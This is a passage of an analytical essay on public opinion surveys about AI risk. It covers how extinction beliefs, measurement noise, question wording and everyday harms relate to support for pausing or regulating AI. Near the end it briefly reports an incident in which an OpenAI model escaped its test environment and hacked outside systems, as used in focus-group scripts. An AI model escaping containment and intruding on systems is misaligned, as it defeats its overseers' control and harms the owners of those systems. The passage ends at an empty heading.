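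People who trusted technology firms were not clearly less supportive of regulation, although the US results on slowdowns might lead one to expect that they would be. But supporting regulation is different from supporting a slowdown. Someone with a high opinion of AI companies can agree that AI needs rules, and may expect those companies to follow them, while still thinking it a mistake to slow them down. Trust may affect whom people want in charge more than whether they want rules. When Lundgren and Tallberg had people choose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, people with more trust in their government more strongly preferred that governments, rather than technology firms, write the rules. People with more trust in the firms had a weaker preference for government, although even they leaned slightly towards it.

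*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 1,330 US adults. Support for further AI development, measured on a seven-point scale, was 0.22 points higher for each point of confidence that science can overcome almost any problem. It was 0.38 points higher for each point of agreement that Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate, but that statement is close to being a policy preference itself, so it would be expected to predict one. Support was only 0.07 points lower for each point of agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI, a surprisingly small difference. Many people apparently want AI to be developed and also want scientists to understand it first, which need not mean wanting less AI in the end.

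### Wanting rules and wanting stricter rules

A German study seems at first to show almost no link between fear of AI and support for regulation. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the polling firm forsa carried out in June 2023. The interviewers did not ask about extinction, but they did ask people whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable.

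The researchers used a Bayesian network instead of a regression. In this kind of diagram, arrows run between survey questions, and the answer to each question depends directly only on the answers to the questions whose arrows point to it. If arrows run from A to B and from B to C, and there is no other route from A to C, the answer to A doesn't help predict the answer to C once the answer to B is known. The researchers used a computer to search for the diagram that best fitted the answers, with a penalty for complexity. They repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and kept the arrows that recurred often enough. They also ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from an opinion to a person's age.

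In the resulting network, one arrow runs from fear of uncontrollable AI to people's views on whether the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough, and another runs from those views to support for legal requirements on AI. No arrow runs directly from fear to support. Cremaschi and colleagues estimate that fear explains 87.7% of the variance in views on the EU rules, but only 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. Views on the EU rules explain 32.9% of the variance in support, and voting intention explains 13.4%.

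The larger published percentages make more sense as shares of the variation that the network can predict, which is a small part of the total, than as ordinary explained variance. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48% said the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed and 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Despite this big difference, a direct calculation from the probabilities in the paper shows that fear accounts for about 9% of the variance in who gives this answer. By the same calculation, views on the EU rules account for about 4.5% of the variance in support for legal requirements, compared with the published 33%.

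The figure for fear and legal requirements is low because about 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements, which left very little disagreement for fear to explain. Combining the paper's probabilities gives support of about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among those who strongly rejected the fear. This is close to the saturation described earlier, in which nearly everyone has already passed the threshold for saying yes. The most fearful Germans differed from the least fearful mainly in how strict they wanted the rules to be.

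Even that finding is less solid than it looks, because only about 23% of respondents had heard of the EU regulation. Many of the others must have judged its strictness from what the interviewer told them, and may have answered "not strict enough" to express their fear of AI. The arrows do not establish causation either, because all the answers come from a single interview, and thinking the rules are weak could make people more afraid.

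The study still matters here because when a survey asks only whether AI should be regulated, and almost everyone says yes, there is little disagreement for risk estimates to explain. A missing link between fear and policy views then reflects the question at least as much as the public. This may also be a small part of why Elsey and Moss found a weaker result for a regulator, although their respondents disagreed more.

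### The claim that catastrophe beliefs predict nothing

In Elsey and Moss's regression, belief in extinction predicted support for a pause even with worry and expected harm held fixed. This is good evidence that catastrophe beliefs are related to whether people want a pause, although the level comparisons alone might suggest otherwise. The belief probably matters for a slowdown or a ban too. The correlations in Bullock and colleagues' survey don't suggest that it matters only for a pause, though their scale doesn't rule this out. Both surveys are from 2023, when few people had thought about the subject for long. The link could have strengthened since then as people had more time to form their views, or party loyalties could have weakened it.

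The claim is easier to defend for regulation. No result here shows a dependable link between belief in extinction and support for regulation in general. But people who expect extinction are a minority of those who want AI regulated, and most of the others want it for other reasons. We would therefore expect a weak link even if everyone who feared extinction wanted regulation because of that fear.

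More recent studies often measure views on both catastrophe and policy without relating the two. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people at a Harvard talk how likely AI was to cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and whether reducing that risk should be a global priority. They did not report whether people who gave higher probabilities were more likely to agree that it should. The audience was poorly suited to such a test, because 93% agreed before the talk began.

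In a test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people, while messages about jobs and children had the most. This helps campaigners choose a message, but it doesn't rule out a link between belief in extinction and policy preferences. A message about extinction may do nothing for the many readers who think extinction unlikely, while the few who think it likely are already the strongest supporters of a pause.

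## How noisy probability answers hide or distort the link

A survey can find only a weak link between catastrophe estimates and policy preferences even when the real link is strong, because people give only rough estimates of the probability of extinction. The format of the question can also raise or lower a whole group's estimates, in one survey by a factor of 600,000.

### What people mean by a number

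In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, the think tank that published the survey by Elsey and Moss, asked US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From 2,407 responses, it estimated that US adults' median answer would be 15% and their mean 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say there was no chance. On a verbal scale two months earlier, 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely". If half the public would give 15% or more and two thirds would say "not at all likely", at least one person in six would do both. The time limits may account for some of this, since the verbal questions covered 10 and 50 years and 2100 was 77 years away. But Rethink Priorities cautions that people who answer in percentages may not fully grasp what their answers imply.

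Some people answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea. If a fifth of respondents did this and everyone else's answers averaged 20%, the mean would be 26%, the same as in the June survey, but nobody knows whether that many did. These respondents look like some of the most worried people in the sample even though they have no view, and if their views on a pause are just as vague, they weaken the correlation between catastrophe estimates and support for a pause.

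People also round. Someone with a vague sense of "a small chance" may write 0, 1% or 5%, whichever comes to mind first. In the earlier decision-rule example, a person supports a pause that removes a tenth of the risk only if her estimate is above 1%, so rounding could put her answer on either side of that threshold. Others may repeat a number they have heard. Axios reported in September 2026 that millions of people had just learned of researchers' odds of 10%, 20% or more, and anyone polled since then may write 10% because it was in the news.

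Even people who deal with risk professionally have little feel for small probabilities. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. Karger thinks most people can't tell apart 1%, one in 10,000 and one in a million, because they rarely encounter such unlikely events in a normal day. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a different problem. Medical specialists who were asked to mark many probabilities on a single line from 0 to 1 felt uncomfortable with the scale, and seemed to space their marks so that the line looked neat.

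The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, points out that people usually treat tiny chances as zero but overweight them once someone asks about them. A poll about extinction may therefore create part of the worry it measures.

Many questions also set no time limit, so each respondent has to pick one. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports a study in which 395 people in the United States gave median chances of human extinction, from any cause, of 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The period also matters among people who have studied the subject. Karger describes a group of sceptics about AI risk whose short-run estimate was about 0.1%. When he and his colleagues asked about the next 1,000 years, and about a wider set of disasters that included the loss of half the human population, the sceptics said 30%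 and a group worried about AI said 40%.

Many people probably don't form an answer until someone asks them the question. In April 2023, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same poll, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it, although the first question covered both. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific story more plausible than the general event that includes it. Concern is not a probability, so these answers don't strictly contradict each other, but some people evidently became concerned as the poll named specific threats.

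A few respondents may also hide what they think. Elsey and Moss asked people to guess how many Americans considered extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said so themselves. Some respondents may have held back for fear of sounding unhinged, or people may have overestimated how worried others were.

### How the format moves the answer

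Two US polls in 2023 that set no time limit gave similar results. The YouGov poll produced the 44% mentioned earlier. In the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which supplied the data for Bullock and colleagues, 47.9% of people with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). The share of all adults would be somewhat lower. Elsey and Moss's questions, which did set time limits, gave far lower figures.

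A much larger effect appeared in a survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In this 2022 project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, for the probability of various disasters. It also surveyed members of the public. Williams, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes this sample as college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US.

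When the graduates first answered in percentages, their median was 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. The AI figure lay between the final medians of the superforecasters (0.38%) and the AI experts (3%). The institute then showed the same people about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

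| Poll | Period | Answer format | Result for extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 10 years | Verbal scale | 9% say moderately likely or more |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 50 years | Verbal scale | 22% say moderately likely or more |
| YouGov, April 2023 | None | Verbal scale | 44% say very or somewhat likely |
| AIMS, summer 2023, in Anthis and colleagues | None | Agree or disagree | 47.9% agree it is likely |
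| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | By 2100 | Percentage | Median 15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, in 80,000 Hours | By 2100 | Percentage | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, in 80,000 Hours | By 2100 | 1 in X, with examples | Median 1 in 30 million |

In the earlier example of the decision rule, a 2% estimate was enough to justify a pause that costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk. With an estimate of 1 in 30 million, the expected gain is only about 0.000003, far below the cost. The same supporter of a pause would therefore look consistent or very inconsistent depending on which question they were asked.

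Neither median is a reliable measure of what these people believe. Karger says that when the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one left. They may have been trying to say "very unlikely" in whatever terms were available. The second survey also changed both the examples and the answer format, from percentages to odds. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed separating the effects of these changes by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group odds with more ordinary examples.

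Odds also confuse people. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", and some think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. When asked to fill in the X in "1 in X", anyone who made that mistake would enter a large number to express a large risk. This mistake probably explains little of a fall this big.

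Examples can improve an estimate as well as distort it. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true value of about one in 50,000. Extinction estimates have no true value to check against, so we can't tell whether the examples helped.

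The two percentage questions in the table are nearly identical, yet one median is more than seven times the other. The samples differed, and the institute's survey ran alongside a tournament that ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Respondents to the June 2023 survey also gave their opinion of a public statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which may have made extinction from AI seem more likely. Wording also changes AI researchers' estimates, but by much less than 600,000-fold.

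When the wording stays the same, group totals barely move, but individuals may still change their answers. YouGov's question on concern about AI ending the human race found 46% concerned in two April 2023 polls, even though the second changed the preceding questions, and YouGov (2023) found 43% in November. If a tenth of the public switched from concerned to unconcerned and another tenth switched the other way, the total would stay the same, but the correlation with policy preferences could change because it depends on individual answers.

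### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose a pollster asks people the same question twice, a few weeks apart. If nobody changes their mind or repeats a remembered answer, the differences between their two answers are noise. The correlation between the two sets of answers then gives the question's reliability, the share of the variation that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.40, 60% of the variation is noise.

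Noise in either of two questions weakens the correlation between them, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Random errors spread the answers out but don't rise and fall with anything else. A correlation divides how much two sets of answers move together by how spread out each set is, so the extra spread makes the correlation smaller.

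If the true correlation between catastrophe estimates and support for a pause is 0.50, and the reliability is 0.40 for the estimates and 0.80 for the policy answers, the correlation in the survey will be 0.50 × √(0.40 × 0.80), or about 0.28. The estimates will then appear to account for 8% of the variation in policy views (0.28²) instead of the true 25% (0.50²). With these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.57.

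The 0.40 is a guess, but retests of more familiar questions suggest it is reasonable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines two surveys that asked people more than once how much financial risk they were willing to take. In a US survey of 3,712 households, the correlation between answers given in 2007 and 2009 was 0.47. In a Berlin study with a 0-to-10 scale, it was 0.54, and a third of people changed their answer by two points or more. Answers about human extinction may well be less steady, because most adults have had to decide what to do with their savings but few have ever needed a probability for extinction.

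However, a retest counts a real change of mind as noise, so *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats retest figures as a lower bound on reliability. This matters especially for the American figure, because a financial crisis came between the two interviews.

The formula deals only with random errors. A person who writes 50% every time she has no idea would give the same answer on a retest, so the retest would not reveal that she is guessing.

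Open percentages can hide a link even without noise. An ordinary correlation treats the step from 0 to 2% as a twenty-fifth of the step from 0 to 50%, although under the decision rule the smaller step may be what changes a person's policy preference. The few people who answer 80% or 90% then have a large influence on the result. Researchers can avoid this by using only the order of the answers, or by letting each step have its own effect, as Elsey and Moss did.

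### How credit moves to a better-measured rival

In a regression with several predictors, noise also makes the wrong predictor look important. Suppose that support for a pause depends only on belief in extinction, with a correlation of 0.50, and that belief in extinction has a correlation of 0.60 with a general expectation that AI will do harm. The general expectation still has a correlation of 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 with support for a pause, despite having no effect of its own, because people who expect extinction tend to expect other harms too.

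If the survey measured everything perfectly, the regression would give belief in extinction a standardised coefficient of 0.50 and general harm a coefficient of zero. Now let the survey measure belief in extinction with a reliability of 0.50, and the other two perfectly. Both correlations that involve belief shrink by √0.50. The one with support falls from 0.50 to 0.354 and the one with general harm falls from 0.60 to 0.424. The coefficients become:

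belief in extinction: (0.354 − 0.424 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.424²) ≈ 0.28

general harm: (0.30 − 0.424 × 0.354) / (1 − 0.424²) ≈ 0.18

A noisy answer captures only part of what a person believes about extinction. Her answer about general harm is a clue to the rest, so it helps to predict her view on a pause even though harm plays no part in that view. The noisier the extinction question, the more credit moves:

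| Reliability of the extinction question | Coefficient for belief in extinction | Coefficient for general harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

With a reliability below 0.36, a researcher would conclude that general harm matters more than extinction, when in fact it doesn't matter at all.

This problem could affect Elsey and Moss's regressions, which hold worry and expected harm fixed. Belief in extinction still predicted support for a pause, so its real role may be larger than their model suggests. Noise might also partly explain why they found no robust link between belief in extinction and support for a federal regulator.

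This assumes that the extinction question is the noisier one, which is probably true because people can more easily say whether they expect AI to do more good than harm than put odds on an unprecedented event. But answers about good and harm are noisy too. Elsey and Moss found that 48% expected more good than harm, whereas Monmouth University had found 9% two months earlier, using fewer answer options and describing AI as computers that "can think for themselves". If the harm question were noisier, credit would shift towards the extinction question instead.

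The same problem would affect the test proposed earlier for Bullock and colleagues' data, which compares their one extinction item with the average of the three other harm items. If all four items measured the same attitude equally well, a single item would have a reliability of about 0.65 and the average of three about 0.85. The average would then have the larger coefficient even if extinction mattered no less than the other harms.

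### How similar questions can inflate the link

Errors can also make a correlation too strong if the same error affects both answers. One such error is the tendency to agree with any statement, and the AIMS answers on regulation discussed earlier show some signs of it. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% agreed with a statement supporting regulation that slows AI development and 37% agreed with one opposing it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% agreed with both statements. Anthis and colleagues also found that 57.2% expected humanity to be able to control powerful AI, while 47.9% thought it likely to cause extinction. This is weaker evidence of a tendency to agree, since a person could expect humans to control AI and use it to kill everyone.

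Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, used the AIMS data to build a risk scale that partly guards against people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. It averages answers to three statements, and agreeing with one of them, on humanity's ability to control AI, counts as low concern. Agreeing with the other two still raises the score, as does agreeing with any of the three statements in their scale of support for bans. The correlation they found between the two scales may therefore partly reflect the tendency to agree.

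The tendency to agree can have a large effect on the correlation even if it accounts for only a modest share of the variation in answers. Suppose that 40% of the variation in answers about extinction is real belief, 20% is the tendency to agree and 40% is random noise. For the policy answers, suppose the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. If the true correlation is again 0.50, the observed correlation will be 0.50 × √(0.40 × 0.60) + √(0.20 × 0.20), or about 0.44. This is close to the true value, but nearly half of it comes from the tendency to agree.

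Correcting this result for noise would make it less accurate. A person who tends to agree will do so again next month, so retests would give reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.80. Dividing 0.44 by √(0.60 × 0.80) gives 0.64, well above the true 0.50. Researchers have to remove the shared error before they correct for random error.

Other habits can have the same effect. In the Persuasion Tournament, participants who gave higher probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear disasters. They may have good reasons to think the world is dangerous, or they may just tend to write down bigger numbers. Researchers can test this by asking about several threats and checking whether people's estimates for AI still predict their policy views after controlling for their estimates for the other threats. Rethink Priorities suggested asking about a range of threats to see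 how much of the risk people assign to AI in particular.

### Better ways to measure belief

The most direct remedy for noisy answers is to ask the same people again. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,147 people who answered forecasting questions over seven surveys. Everyone got two of the question sets twice, with the answer formats swapped the second time, which helps show how much a person's forecasts depend on the format. The questions covered ordinary quantities on various topics, not human extinction.

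In the Persuasion Tournament's public survey, the same people answered the AI extinction question twice, which is close to a retest. But the format changed and examples were added between the two answers, so comparing the medians doesn't isolate the effect of the format. It would be more useful to know whether the people who gave the highest percentages also gave the highest odds. If they did, the answers could still rank people by how worried they are, even though the numbers mean very little.

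Researchers can also ask several questions about extinction and average the answers, since random errors partly cancel out. If one question has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three equally reliable questions has a reliability of (3 × 0.40) / (1 + 2 × 0.40), or 0.67. In the earlier example, this would raise the observed correlation from 0.28 to 0.37. The questions could have different time limits and formats, but they must all be about extinction. Bullock and colleagues' four-item risk scale reaches a reliability of 0.88 by including harms that are not catastrophes, so it is a more precise measure of a broader attitude.

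A latent-variable model treats each answer as the sum of an unobserved belief and an error specific to that question. Unlike a simple average, it uses the correlations among answers to estimate how strongly each one reflects the belief. It then relates the belief itself, rather than the noisy answers, to policy views. If the survey includes statements worded in both directions, the model can also include a separate tendency to agree, which keeps that tendency out of the estimated link. The results depend on these assumptions and on the quality of the questions.

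Opinion researchers seem to have only partly applied these methods to AI risk. Bullock and colleagues used several items, reported the reliability of their scale and checked whether one common factor dominated the answers. Elsey and Moss relied on single questions. None of the surveys discussed here appears to have retested the public with an identical extinction question, or to have related a latent belief in extinction to policy views. Karger described an experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov and still under way at the time, to find out which formats give more accurate answers for rare events. Such experiments can use events with known rates, like deaths from lightning, but a format that works for those events may not work for extinction.

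### How much noise can explain

Until someone measures the reliability of extinction estimates, researchers can calculate how unreliable they would have to be to hide a link to policy preferences. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) does a similar calculation to test whether measurement error explains why real people's survey answers are harder to predict than AI-generated ones. Noise could explain the whole gap only if it made up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

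The same calculation works for catastrophe estimates. Suppose a survey found a correlation of only 0.10 between estimates and support for a pause, and the policy answers had a reliability of 0.80. The true correlation could be 0.50 only if the estimates had a reliability of 0.05, which would mean almost every answer was close to random. If the estimates had a reliability of 0.40, the true correlation would be about 0.18. Noise can therefore plausibly halve a correlation, and it can make belief in extinction look like a weaker predictor than belief in general harm in a regression, but it can't plausibly reduce a strong correlation to almost zero.

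Noise appears to weaken the link even less in Bullock and colleagues' results. They found a correlation of 0.60 between perceived risk and support for a slowdown. Correcting for a reliability of 0.88 for risk and an assumed 0.80 for the policy scale raises it to 0.72. This correction doesn't account for people's tendency to agree with survey statements, which could lower the figure.

Random noise is also a poor explanation for the gap between the share of people who expect catastrophe and the share who want a pause. When most people's estimates are below some threshold, random errors will usually push more of them above it than below it. Surveys would then overstate how many people expect a catastrophe, and the true gap would be wider. Question format explains much more of the gap, because it largely determines whether 9% or 48% of the public appears to think extinction is likely. Noise can't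 explain differences between large groups either, since random errors mostly cancel out in an average. Older Americans were less likely to believe in extinction from AI and more supportive of a pause, and averaging repeated answers from each person would probably not change that pattern.

Better measurement would still leave much unexplained. If the true correlation between catastrophe estimates and support for a pause were 0.50, the estimates would leave three quarters of the variation in support unexplained. Even the corrected correlation of 0.72 leaves about half unexplained, and the scale it is based on already counts harm to the respondent and to other people in the USA as risk.

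## Everyday harms as reasons for wanting restraint

People who think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone may still expect it to take jobs, help scammers, spread false information or harm children. In the decision rule, these harms are part of H, which can justify restraint on its own. One simple reading of the polls is that the public wants AI slowed largely because of these everyday harms rather than the risk of extinction.

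Testing this reading requires knowing whether the people who have a given worry are also the ones who want AI slowed. Polls more often measure how many people have the worry, and campaigners' research measures whether a message about it would get people to sign a petition. A worry can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

### How common the worries are

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned") (Travis M., *Study Report*). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, and then the use of AI for authoritarian control, including surveillance. Job losses ranked fourth, concentration of power fifth, autonomous weapons sixth and the gradual handing of control to AI seventh. Superintelligence that could harm humanity ranked 13th, but it still averaged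 above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as did every other concern except the suffering of AI systems.

A concern's rank depends on what else is on the list. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses. Clearer Thinking's list did not include electricity or what children might see. Relationships with AI ranked 15th on that list, but in a European and American survey from the same year, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than about its effect on jobs (57%).

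Many people also suspect the companies' motives. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought that AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power. However, 71% also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the two statements with the highest net agreement among US voters included the claims that AI works against the working man and is installing a rich and powerful elite. Because the wording combines jobs, liberty and power, it's impossible to tell which of these concerns voters shared.

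Open-ended answers avoid the problem of a fixed list. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which polled over 10,000 Americans, found that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers people who disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other priorities mattered more, and many mentioned climate change. Neither survey asked people why they wanted AI slowed down. The Future of Life Institute came closer in its 2025 survey by asking whether particular risks were good reasons not to develop advanced AI. Majorities said they were, but if someone accepts every reason on a list, we can't tell which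 one matters to them.

### Why a worry that everyone shares predicts little

Suppose that half the public supports a slowdown, and that support is always 20 points higher among people with a certain worry than among those without it. The table shows what happens if the worry is rare, fairly common or almost universal. The last column assumes that the worry causes the difference in support.

| Share of people with the worry | Support among them | Support among everyone else | Correlation with support | Fall in support if nobody had the worry |
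|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 48% | 0.12 | 2 points |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 10 points |
| 90% | 52% | 32% | 0.12 | 18 points |

The worry that 90% of people share accounts for 18 of the 50 points of support, far more than the others, but its correlation with support is only 0.12. Because almost everyone has this worry, it can't explain much of why some people support a slowdown and others don't. A rare belief, such as near certainty that AI will kill everyone, could have the same correlation while accounting for only 2 points.

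If nearly everybody worries about scams, that worry could be an important reason for supporting a slowdown even if the two are only weakly correlated. And a clear correlation between belief in extinction and support for a pause, like the one Elsey and Moss found, doesn't show that this belief is the reason for most of the support.

### Job worry as a predictor

Job loss is the everyday harm with the most polling, and people's worry about it varies enough that it could correlate with support for restraint. In a May poll reported in YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 25% were very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, 26% somewhat worried, 25% slightly worried and 24% not worried at all. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked employed people about their own jobs and hours, and 41%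 were somewhat or very worried.

In YouGov's poll, 74% of people who were very worried about jobs were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 48% of the somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who were not worried. The difference is large, but by a rough calculation from these figures, job worry accounts for only about 8% of the variation in who is pessimistic. Pessimists also don't necessarily want restraint, because they can expect AI to make society worse and still think that slowing it down would achieve nothing.

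YouGov did not publish the same breakdown for the question about the pace of AI, but its results by age offer some indirect evidence. Adults under 30 were the most likely to worry about jobs they rely on (60%) but the least likely to say that AI was moving too fast (64%). People aged 65 and over were the most likely to say it was moving too fast (79%). Worry about one's own livelihood evidently can't explain why older people are more inclined to want AI slowed. It could still influence views among people of the same age, and retired people may worry about their grandchildren's jobs.

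The pattern among young adults may also be changing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that they are growing more wary and are concerned that AI will take jobs.

Researchers have struggled to show that worry about jobs is directly linked to policy preferences. In the experiment reported in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025), news about technology and jobs changed support for regulation only modestly on average, but strongly among people who knew more about technology.

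### What gets people to act

The 60% and 57% figures come from a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which works to engage the public on AI risk. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI itself below problems such as war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* reports that people said AI would make almost everything they care about worse. Futurion's *Under ytan* (2026), a Swedish study with the same foundation, found an even more negative view.

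Seismic divided its respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and described two in detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI a lot and trust it more than average, but are twice as likely as others to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. The other, the "World Guardians", feel fairly secure in their own jobs and worry more about future generations, AI in warfare and AI in politics. They are the group most likely to say AI is regulated too little (60%). So the people who most want more rules are not the ones who feel most exposed at work, which fits YouGov's age pattern.

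In the October 2025 message test, researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. For each question, they picked the message that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one that would make them least likely to act. A message scores zero if people pick it equally often for each.

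Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children scored nearly as high. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but reached fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The oldest respondents, most of whom are past working age, were among the most responsive to messages about jobs and children.

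These scores are relative, so they can't show how many people a message would move. If everyone were willing to sign petitions about both extinction and jobs, but slightly more willing to sign the one about jobs, the extinction message would lose every comparison between the two. The average for a theme also depends on how good its three messages are. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the mental health theme, whose other two messages averaged zero. Unlucky wording could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way, although it would have to be very unlucky to explain last place.

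The test also doesn't measure policy support. A mother who wants both a pause on AI and better protection for children may find child protection more urgent and choose that message every time. Her choices would lower the score for existential risk, even though she supports a policy meant to prevent it. People also may not act on the issues they say would make them act. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their job as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

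Two of the four authors work for Seismic, one for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want to build public pressure for AI rules, and Seismic was already promoting everyday harms as the way to do this before the message test. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously and hope that rules won by appealing to concern about jobs and children will reduce catastrophic risks too, so they have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. The test is reasonable evidence about what a campaign should lead with, but very weak evidence about why people support a slowdown.

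### Fear of losing control

Some worries don't fit neatly under either everyday harms or extinction. A person who fears losing control of AI might mean a machine that resists being switched off, which is one of the usual routes to extinction, or equally a bank's software that refuses her a loan and that nobody has the power to overrule. Clearer Thinking partly separated these ideas, and people were more concerned about gradually ceding decisions to AI (ranked seventh) than about superintelligence (13th).

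A large majority of people want AI to remain under control. In the June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. In the same poll, 84% said Congress should make sure that somebody addresses the risk of losing control. AP-NORC found similar agreement in September. Because so few people disagree, answers to these questions can't predict much either.

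The question about this fear in forsa's German telephone survey did divide people. Of the respondents, 40% strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 30% somewhat agreed and 30% disagreed. Cremaschi and colleagues linked this fear to wanting stricter EU rules.

Fear of uncontrollable AI was also closely connected with worry about misinformation. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would spread misinformation, 56% strongly feared uncontrollable AI, compared with 19% of those who strongly disagreed. In the researchers' network, worry about misinformation is related to views on the EU rules only through the fear of losing control. The published probabilities, when combined, imply that about 36% of the people most convinced that AI spreads misinformation would think the rules not strict enough, compared with 24% of the least convinced. The gap was much wider for fear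 of uncontrollable AI itself (48% against 17%, as given earlier). Germans who worried about misinformation thus seem to have wanted stricter rules mainly if they also feared uncontrollable AI. A small direct link may still exist, because the method leaves out weak links.

A real incident can make loss of control seem less remote. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used a dial to record their reactions to messages about AI. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals more than conservatives that catastrophe was worth worrying about. By August, the researchers had replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform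 for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

Seismic ran its test nine months before that incident, so existential risk might not rank last today. But Engagious changed other parts of the script too, and focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would respond.

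### Everyday harms and extinction together

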